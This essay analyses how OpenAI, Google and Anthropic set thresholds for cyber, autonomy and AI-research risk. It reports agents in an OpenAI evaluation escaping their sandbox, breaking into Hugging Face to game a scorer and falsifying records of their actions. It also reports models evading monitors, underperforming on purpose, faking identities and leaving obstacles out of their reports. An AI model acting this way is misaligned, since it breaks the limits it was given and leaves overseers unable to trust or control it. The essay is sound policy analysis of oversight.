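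The published evidence therefore shows Astra defeating two hardened targets, a browser and an operating system. It is doubtful that two targets count as "many", and OpenAI has never put a number on the word. Someone ruling on the clause as a contract would probably want more examples and want to know how often Astra failed on comparable targets. The second condition doesn't mention "many", so two targets might be enough for it, but people could then dispute whether a chain of exploits counts as a "novel strategy". OpenAI says Astra meets the threshold but doesn't say which condition it satisfied.

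OpenAI also loosens the condition on human involvement when it explains the threshold to the public. It says Astra can find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A system that needed a person's guidance at every third step would fail the original condition but meet this one. OpenAI is hardly concealing anything, since it prints the official wording too, and its experts followed a stricter rule than the paraphrase. But if the company that wrote the clause switches between two standards in one announcement, other readers will too.

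These doubts don't make the rating a mistake. The framework calls for a judgement on all the evidence, and OpenAI chose the more cautious rating despite its interest in releasing the model quickly. A developer that wanted to avoid the stricter rating could have cited the seven Elite challenges and the word "many" to justify rating Astra only High.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Without waiting to be sure, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading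 developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

On 18 August many Astra projects were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring, in which automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions and send the most serious alerts to staff. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by whatever it monitors.

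The company restarted the large training run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Most customers did not get the abilities that led to the Critical rating. In OpenAI's tests of defensive security work, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% when it had the permissions OpenAI gives to approved defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government was among the small group with early access to the advanced functions.

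OpenAI never applied the framework's instruction to "halt further development" quite as written. In early August it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, so it stopped only the work that failed its new security rules and continued some training and evaluation. By the time it confirmed the rating, it considered the safeguards sufficient and no longer had a reason to halt. A strict reader might say that OpenAI postponed the finding until it would no longer require a halt. A more generous and probably fairer reading is that OpenAI took precautions weeks before it had proof, which is what a threshold is meant to achieve. Either way, OpenAI chose what to stop and when it could resume.

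OpenAI also judged the safeguards without an up-to-date standard. In April 2025 it wrote in its framework that it expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision.

The threshold caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A spokesperson told Fortune that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra. Fortune (2026) calls the August measures the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. Because the two causes came so close together, nobody can say how long the clause alone would have delayed the model.

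### Why the safeguards covered internal use

A threshold for misuse naturally applies to release, because misuse requires someone who wants to cause harm, and a company can vet its employees far more easily than its customers. Google follows this reasoning in its framework. Its "Cyber uplift level 1" covers help with high-impact cyberattacks and uses the same measure as for biological weapons, which is added expected harm at severe scale. The level has no condition about autonomy. Once a model reaches it, Google must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before external deployment, but not before internal use or further development. It considers background checks and restricted access enough to deal with malicious insiders.

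If the model can carry out an attack by itself, vetting the staff is no longer enough, so OpenAI planned for both a malicious person using Astra and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second could happen during training, months before any customer sees the model. OpenAI's framework lists several arguments a developer can make that a misaligned model, one that doesn't behave as its developers intended, would still be safe. The first is that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks autonomously. A developer can no longer make that argument once the model meets the Critical condition, and has to rely on the model's good behaviour, on monitoring by people and software, or on restricting what the model can access.

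OpenAI used all of these measures for Astra. It encrypted stored copies of the model, isolated the computers on which it ran and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Even after that, staff access was restricted at first. OpenAI later adapted the internal monitoring for customers, partly to catch agents that go beyond what their users asked for.

There was some evidence that this danger was real. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an August article on a US congressman's website, reports Meta's disclosure that a model it was still developing had hacked a third party's system. An outside testing company had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. A rule that took effect only on release would not yet have applied to the model.

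OpenAI then tested whether models would take a tempting shortcut, giving them extremely hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment and watching whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The model with the lower capability rating therefore behaved much worse. An autonomy threshold would not capture this difference, because it measures what a model could do unaided and not what it tends to do. Astra's result is only partly reassuring, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In a separate simulation of ordinary work at OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for Sol.

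Google might still guard a model like Astra when using it internally, because another part of its framework, on models that might undermine human control, covers high-risk internal use. But the cyber threshold would not trigger those protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. According to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the October 2024 version said only that cyber operations "require significant investigation". None of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version is about cyberattack. The closest one covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It is about sabotage and applies to use within AI companies.

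Anthropic does assess the risk of hacking, but under a separate document, the Anthropic Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's law on advanced AI. It also trains and filters its models to block dangerous cybersecurity tasks, and has proposed a scale for rating how badly a given trick undermines those safeguards. But the *Responsible Scaling Policy* itself sets no level of hacking ability at which the company's duties change.

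### Would a skill threshold have fired sooner?

A threshold based on skill would be unlikely to have missed Astra, which had a perfect score on ExploitBench. It would probably have taken effect well before Astra existed. OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used to identify High cyber capability because models had saturated them. But a skill threshold would have missed the reason for guarding the model inside the company. A model can score highly on set exercises and still get lost without a specialist, and such a model would not call for an urgent security response.

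For misuse, waiting for full autonomy is too late. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. A threshold requiring work "without human intervention" would not have covered the campaign because of those few decisions, even though they did nothing to protect the organisations under attack.

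OpenAI would answer that High, not Critical, is meant to cover such cases. That is a reasonable defence of having two levels, but it also means that here, as in biology, the autonomy condition adds little protection against human attackers. At most, it identifies the point at which an attacker no longer needs expertise or a team. Far more people could then attempt a serious attack, which may justify tighter limits on access even where High safeguards already exist.

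Requiring work without human intervention should suit unauthorised actions by the model itself better, since the problem there is that no human is involved. But the threshold was still crossed late. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so whatever did the damage had not crossed the threshold. An agent can cause trouble by breaking into one poorly protected system within reach, which is far easier than defeating many hardened ones, as the threshold requires.

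OpenAI seems to have drawn much the same conclusion. Since August 2026 it has required its new monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to train or evaluate a model with tools, if that model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated only High. The trigger is now a comparison with an earlier model and includes no condition about human intervention.

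## Why did companies drop thresholds for autonomy as such?

Company policies once had a threshold aimed directly at a model that acts for itself and that nobody can switch off. The idea came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that became METR in 2023. A developer can normally retrain or shut down a model that misbehaves, because the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer could no longer do this if the model could copy its weights to other machines, earn or steal the money to keep them running, and handle problems as they arose. ARC Evals called this set of abilities autonomous replication and adaptation.

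A threshold at this level was attractive because nobody had to predict how a model that reached it would cause a disaster. A model that couldn't keep itself running would probably struggle to do catastrophic harm without human help, so one set of tests could offer some reassurance about many risks. Tests in 2023 did offer that reassurance. ARC Evals gave agents built on GPT-4 and Claude twelve tasks related to replication, and the agents completed only the easiest.

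Three leading developers soon wrote versions of the idea into their policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, made replication ability a trigger for its "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter set of security and deployment measures. In December 2023, OpenAI made "Model Autonomy" one of four risk categories in its first Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) listed autonomy alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research.

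Google DeepMind had a somewhat different danger in mind. Dragan and colleagues mainly asked how far "threat actors" could use an autonomous model to do severe harm. The developer's best defences against a criminal setting a model loose are to keep the weights secure and control who uses the model, and they emphasise those measures. Neither does much about a model that causes harm on its own while the developer is still training or testing it.

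### How the thresholds disappeared

Anthropic was the first to weaken its threshold, in October 2024. It explained in its changelog that it had adopted the replication threshold to have some trigger in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed the abilities it covered, "at the levels we initially considered", called for ASL-3 safeguards. It therefore turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint led to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but did not automatically require them.

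The explanation is plausible, since copying files to a rented server is fairly ordinary system administration, and a model that can do it may still be easy to find and shut down. But if the original level was too low, the obvious remedy was to raise it. Anthropic instead added a threshold for AI research and left replication without a level of its own.

The tests had also been hard to keep fixed. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that it replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks in its 2023 policy with ones it considered better, although the policy arguably required an amendment first. Its current policy also no longer has the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, falls within that range.

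In April 2025, OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own tracked category and moved the rest of the old autonomy category into two "Research Categories", Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. OpenAI studies the risks in these categories but sets no High or Critical level for them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

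OpenAI said that the Research Categories could involve severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria, and that it was still developing threat models (accounts of how the harm would come about) and evaluations for them. This suggests that the categories fell short on plausibility and measurability. Requiring a risk to be measurable is reasonable if the threshold is meant to stop a release, since a company must be able to tell whether a model has crossed it. But the requirement also lets a company leave a risk untracked for as long as it fails to build a good test.

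Fortune (2025) reports that several people praised OpenAI for putting more emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also welcomes the Research Categories, and argues that the new framework handles misaligned models used inside the company much better than the old one did. But it objects that only cyber capability clearly triggers safeguards against misalignment. Long-range autonomy might also be crucial for triggering them, but the framework leaves its role unclear. OpenAI's promise to publish test results also covers only the tracked categories.

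In February 2025, Google replaced its autonomy level with two levels of "instrumental reasoning", without giving a reason in its version history. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the new levels as warning levels for when a model "starts to think deceptively".

### From escaping to deceiving

The instrumental reasoning levels concern a model's ability to evade its overseers, not the ability to operate without them that the replication threshold covered. Google's current version, the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, keeps this focus. It combines situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level if it has enough of both that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human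 control" without further safeguards.

The change better suits a model that does its damage inside the company. Such a model could sabotage a safety test without renting a server or earning any money. Flynn and colleagues similarly argue for adding misalignment protocols to Google's AI research levels, because a model at those levels may act without direction and will probably already be part of how the company develops and deploys AI.

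In April 2026 Google placed stealth and situational awareness among its "tracked" levels, which cover significant but not severe harm. A model whose abilities reach this level gets periodic risk assessments, and Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. Google can also accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have the dangerous propensities. These requirements apply to external deployment and to high-risk internal deployment, such as automating AI research, but not to further development of the model.

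Anthropic's replacement threshold, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers AI systems that are heavily relied on, have access to sensitive assets, and are moderately capable of autonomous operation and subterfuge. It applies only if these conditions together make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

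This threshold depends partly on exercised autonomy, because reliance and access depend on how people use a model. The same model could meet the threshold while writing the training code for its successor but not while answering customers' questions. That makes sense, because taking away access reduces the danger. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, the threshold will matter most inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

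Anthropic asks what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", so the threshold doesn't require evidence that the model wants to sabotage anything. Since the sabotage need only be plausible, the threshold should take effect early. It is also vague, because Anthropic doesn't say how to test for moderate subterfuge or measure heavy reliance. Anthropic itself decides whether a system qualifies.

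Crossing the threshold mostly creates a duty to explain. Anthropic plans to publish reports every three to six months that describe its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall risk. For the whole industry, it recommends a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first this argument may rest largely on what the systems cannot do. Later it would probably need restrictions on access, monitoring, and evidence that the systems don't tend to deceive.

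Anthropic had already begun to make these reports less dependent on thresholds. Its earlier policy required a case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it liked. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's newer monitoring rule works in much the same way but uses GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

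### Can models now replicate themselves?

About a week after OpenAI moved replication to its Research Categories, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. It splits replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing copies on new computers and keeping them running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 families. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last.

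Success at the individual steps of self-replication doesn't show that a model can complete the whole process. A copy may get onto a rented computer but fail to pay the bill, and a model that needs ten attempts may not get them if the first alerts the security team. The institute concluded that the models of early 2025 were not a credible threat. By the end of that year, though, it reported success rates of about 60% on its self-replication tests, compared with 5% for models from 2023.

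These results weaken the suggestion that replication was too speculative to measure. They also partly support Anthropic's view that the early levels were too low, since a model could pass many of the tasks and still be far from surviving on its own. But the scores come from simplified settings and from models that are old by late 2026. A breach in July 2026 gives newer evidence about some of the same abilities outside a simulation.

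### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned a shared service for installing software into a message board and also used it to reach the internet. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data and credentials. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

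An internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this, and agents running on Sol also took part. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work to more agents.

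The agents were trying to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the attempt to look up solutions online as a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct flags, but they believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong route, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack gained them nothing.

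Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while a few refused. Some also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its investigation has limits because the three researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

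OpenAI had missed earlier signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Other developers have had similar, smaller incidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also reported escapes from test environments, and that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing.

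### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest run for longer, and locked away the research model's weights. It separated test environments more strictly from the internet and from one another, and extended its monitoring to evaluations. It also began training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

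The monitoring should help, at least against a repeat. OpenAI already monitored much of its training and internal coding, but not these evaluations. It ran its current monitoring on the records and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That result somewhat overstates how well the monitoring would catch a new problem, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident.

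OpenAI responded to this incident with a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag, a "honeypot", outside the assigned target. Extracting the second flag took about as much skill as some of the benchmark's easier tasks. Astra solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of cases, so it usually failed the task and still did not cheat. OpenAI says it did not design training environments to match the test, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks.

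A zero on one test doesn't show that Astra respects limits in other settings. The UK AI Security Institute put it in simulated cyber exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. In some runs, it invented fake identities to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it's harder to know what it would do on a real network.

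### Which threshold would have covered the breach?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include risks from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". This fits the incident well, but a definition of the harm doesn't determine which models need safeguards before it happens. The table applies the thresholds, including some that did not bind OpenAI, to what is publicly known about the agents.

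| Threshold | Would the agents have met it? | Would it have required safeguards during the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 replication threshold | Probably, given how low the level was | Unlikely; its safeguards mainly addressed theft and misuse |
| OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol; probably for the research model | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Nothing published suggests so | Yes |
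| Google's stealth and situational awareness level | Probably | Probably not, because further development is exempt |
| Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems | Autonomy and subterfuge, yes; reliance and access, no | No |

The uncertain entry for OpenAI's High level matters most because that threshold was in force. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets this threshold as probably requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, perhaps only if the model also has long-range autonomy. An evaluation may not count as a deployment. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do. This is normal in capability testing, but it means a dangerous model is least restrained during such tests.

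Google's level has a similar gap. Agents that discovered how their test environment worked and got around its restrictions seem to have had both situational awareness and stealth. But Google defines internal deployment as release to employees for internal use, so a model under test would more naturally count as part of further development, for which the level requires no deployment safeguards.

Anthropic's threshold fails for another reason. Nobody relied on the ExploitGym agents, and OpenAI had not given them access to sensitive assets, but they obtained it themselves. If a model can do that, the access its developer intended to give it is a poor guide to what it can reach. Anthropic could fairly reply that the threshold is meant for sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely, and that the breach fell far short of that. But then a company could have a very serious warning of lost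 control without crossing the threshold written for misaligned systems.

Bringing back the replication threshold would not have closed the gap by itself. The old threshold was built around a model leaving its developer, but these agents did their damage while OpenAI was still hosting them, so they had no need to pay for computers. OpenAI reports no copying of model weights to outside machines. A threshold low enough to catch these agents would also have needed a duty that covered internal testing.

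There is a better case for including long-range autonomy among the tracked risks. The agents that drove the incident worked for an exceptionally long time and kept trying after legitimate methods had failed. OpenAI itself called the research model "highly persistent". If OpenAI had tracked this ability, it would have had a reason to measure it before the test. The company now seems to give it some weight. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says its framework requires safeguards for internal deployment because of the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously".

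After the incident, it would be hard to argue that loss of control is implausible or impossible to test for. OpenAI could still argue that the risk doesn't meet its severity criterion, since it uses "severe" only for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the breach was far smaller. But the same criteria are meant to be used to identify dangers before they reach full scale, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

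A new threshold for stealth would rate Astra as more dangerous than Sol, while the honeypot test suggests the opposite. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. It was also better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Relying on the honeypot result alone would be risky, because a clean result is less trustworthy when a model can hide bad behaviour. It would be safer to start monitoring a model based on its ability, and to use evidence of good behaviour only when deciding whether to relax the monitoring.

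## Should AI research thresholds count independence or speed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google weakened or dropped their thresholds for autonomy as such, but all three have a full threshold for AI R&D automation, meaning AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. One worry is speed. OpenAI thinks a large acceleration could create new risks faster than its present oversight could identify and reduce them, and Anthropic thinks it could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. The other is that people will lose track of the work. Anthropic notes that by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind a company's own risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

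A speed threshold suits concerns about the pace of AI research, and an independence threshold suits concerns about oversight. All three companies use some of each.

### What each company counts

Anthropic has changed its wording the most. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the higher one if it could make AI systems improve dramatically faster.

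The policy in force since July 2026 has no entry-level test. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase. The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. An increase that comes from hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't count. The threshold formally covers other fields, such as energy and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

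OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold measures uplift, as OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons does, but the uplift is to OpenAI's own staff.

OpenAI describes Critical as "fully automated AI R&D" but accepts either of two signs of it. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is that a model produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. A company could in principle reach that speed with people still doing part of the research, so the second sign doesn't strictly require full automation.

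Google sets separate thresholds for speed and independence. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers" at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" presumably means each of these teams, but a company that wanted an early warning could read it as at least one of them.

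| Threshold | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: automates an entry-level researcher's work | Autonomy | A written case that Anthropic has dealt with the main misalignment risks |
| Anthropic, 2026: replaces the research staff at up to five times the cost | Autonomy, with a cost limit | Security research, logging and AI-assisted review of all critical AI development, outside review of risk reports |
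| Anthropic, 2026: pace of AI progress doubles | Speed | The same |
| OpenAI High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher | Uplift | Stronger security |
| OpenAI Critical: superhuman research agent | Skill, and probably autonomy | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI Critical: a generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | Speed | The same halt |
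| Google acceleration level 1 | Speed, in actual use | Stronger security, and a risk review before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google automation level 1 | Autonomy, with a cost limit | Google recommends still stronger security, if the whole field adopts it; the same review |

Unlike the other properties in the table, speed is a property of a company rather than a model. Nobody can measure how much a model speeds up research until researchers have used it. Google therefore allows itself to use evidence about its own progress as well as tests. It reasons that attackers might work harder than Google at getting a model to help with dangerous biology or hacking, but that nobody is likely to put much more effort than Google into AI research.

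The difference also affects what a thief would gain by stealing a model's weights. Google expects acceleration to come from many models built into the company's working methods, so one stolen set of weights would give the thief only part of that speedup. A model that could replace a whole team would be worth far more on its own, and Google recommends a higher level of security for it. This is a good reason to test for independence even if speed is the main concern, because a thief who stole the weights would also get the model's ability to work alone.

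### How much independence does speed require?

Research can become much faster while people still do an important part of it. If AI takes over tasks that filled 90 days of a 100-day project and does them 20 times faster, those tasks take 4.5 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the whole project takes 14.5 days instead of 100, which is about 6.9 times faster.

If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the table, s is always 20 and only p changes.

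| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of the whole project | Share of the project's new length spent on people's work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 95% |
| 80% | 4.2 times | 83% |
| 90% | 6.9 times | 69% |
| 95% | 10.3 times | 51% |
| 99% | 16.8 times | 17% |
| 100% | 20 times | 0% |

On these assumptions, AI needs to do about 53% of the work to double the speed of research and about 84% to make it five times as fast. A threshold that took effect only when AI could do all the work would miss these speedups.

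Full independence still affects how far the acceleration goes. Going from 90% to 100% automation makes the project almost three times faster again. At 90%, people do a tenth of the original work but account for more than two-thirds of the time. A company in a race would try to cut that time first, including the time people spend checking the AI's work. So research can speed up before AI is fully independent, and the speedup can then create pressure for full independence.

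The calculation is crude. It assumes that people and AI take turns. If people could do their ten days of work while the AI did its own, the project would take ten days and go ten times faster. But if people had to spend longer reviewing a much larger volume of AI work, the gain would shrink.

AI models could also become independent without speeding up research. A company whose models could do all its research, but only at the old pace and for five times the money, would cross Anthropic's threshold for replacing its staff. Progress might not accelerate until the models became cheaper. But if the company did make the switch, no human researcher would know first-hand how it built its next model, and a threshold based on speed alone would not cover this. Anthropic's either-or wording covers both cases.

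### Why faster research means less than proportionally faster progress

AI progress depends on more than research work. Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a large training run takes weeks no matter how quickly someone writes the code. Good ideas may also become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic described the AI research threshold in its policy as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, Anthropic explained in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

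In Anthropic's example, a company in a normal year trains with three times as much compute as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective. The two gains multiply, so the company's effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which makes the total growth 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

This is a demanding standard if AI speeds up only the research. Automated researchers can improve algorithms, but they don't directly make chip factories or power stations grow faster. In Anthropic's example, if compute still only triples in a year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Doubling the pace of overall progress therefore requires algorithms to improve three times as fast as before, and a fivefold pace requires them to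 improve nine times as fast.

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms contribute equally to a normal year's progress, so the overall pace is the average of their two rates. If algorithms improve 6.9 times as fast, matching the speedup in the research project, and compute grows as before, overall progress is (1 + 6.9) / 2, or about 4 times as fast. But if algorithms improve only with the square root of research speed, because experiments still need chips and new ideas get harder to find, they improve 2.6 times as fast and overall progress is 1.8 times as fast.

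The square root is only an illustration, and nobody knows the right figure with much confidence. But it shows that the same company, with AI doing 90% of the work, could be well past Anthropic's doubling or just short of it. It would not reach OpenAI's fivefold pace in either case.

### How close are the companies?

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, though it was finding that threshold hard to rule out. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy, and the current version does not include the entry-level test. Readers may suspect that Anthropic raised the threshold because its models were about to reach it.

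Still, there is a good reason for the change. If entry-level work makes up a fifth of a project, automating all of it makes the project at most 1.25 times faster, which is little cause for alarm. The old test was more useful as a warning about oversight, because a model that can do a whole job inside an AI company has many chances to interfere with what it builds. Anthropic now covers that danger with its separate threshold for misaligned systems.

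#### Why OpenAI first rated Astra below High

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 measured skill at set tasks. In the most realistic test, the model had to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of research ability because it involves searching through a lot of information but doesn't require building anything new. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI says this was below its indicative threshold for High. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a little luck could move a model across the threshold.

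In another test, the model had to make a small language model train faster on a single chip. The score is the share of the original training time saved. The best human solution scores 72.38%, or about 3.6 times faster training. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that tuning a small model doesn't show that a model can design and run a frontier training project. The remaining tests covered writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips, improving an existing model within five hours, and machine-learning competitions.

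The High threshold describes how much more OpenAI's researchers can do with the model's help, and none of these tests measures that. The company could estimate it from its own projects, as Google allows itself to do. A controlled comparison, with some teams using the new model and others an older one, would be better, although few researchers would want to use the older one.

Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called Astra the automated AI research intern he had been waiting for. That description could be consistent with a rating below High, since an intern is far less capable than a mid-career engineer. Latent Space had early access to Astra and found that it could label data, start and monitor training runs, fix problems and manage 20 to 50 other agents at once. The newsletter compared this to a junior AI engineer's job and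 concluded that OpenAI could automate much of its own engineering. Such a model might well have crossed Anthropic's old entry-level threshold while remaining below OpenAI's High.

OpenAI reached High quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 System Card (2026)*, published eleven weeks after Astra's release, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as below it. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model it has deployed externally, so an unreleased model may have reached High earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting this but doubts that its monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most".

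Mowshowitz also notes from the card that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. These findings are relevant to the worry about oversight because a research team that approves every step still depends on accurate reports from the model. Without them, the team's approval provides less control than a count of human interventions would suggest.

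### Does a fivefold test take effect too late?

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI would stop much too late. If "several months" means six, and the pace is exactly five times that of 2024, the company would make 30 months' worth of progress before meeting the test, which the post rounds up to about three years. The post considers this estimate charitable because a company that had reached five times the old pace would probably go on to ten or twenty. Six months at Anthropic's doubled pace would produce only 12 months' worth of progress, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait that long because an expected doubling counts.

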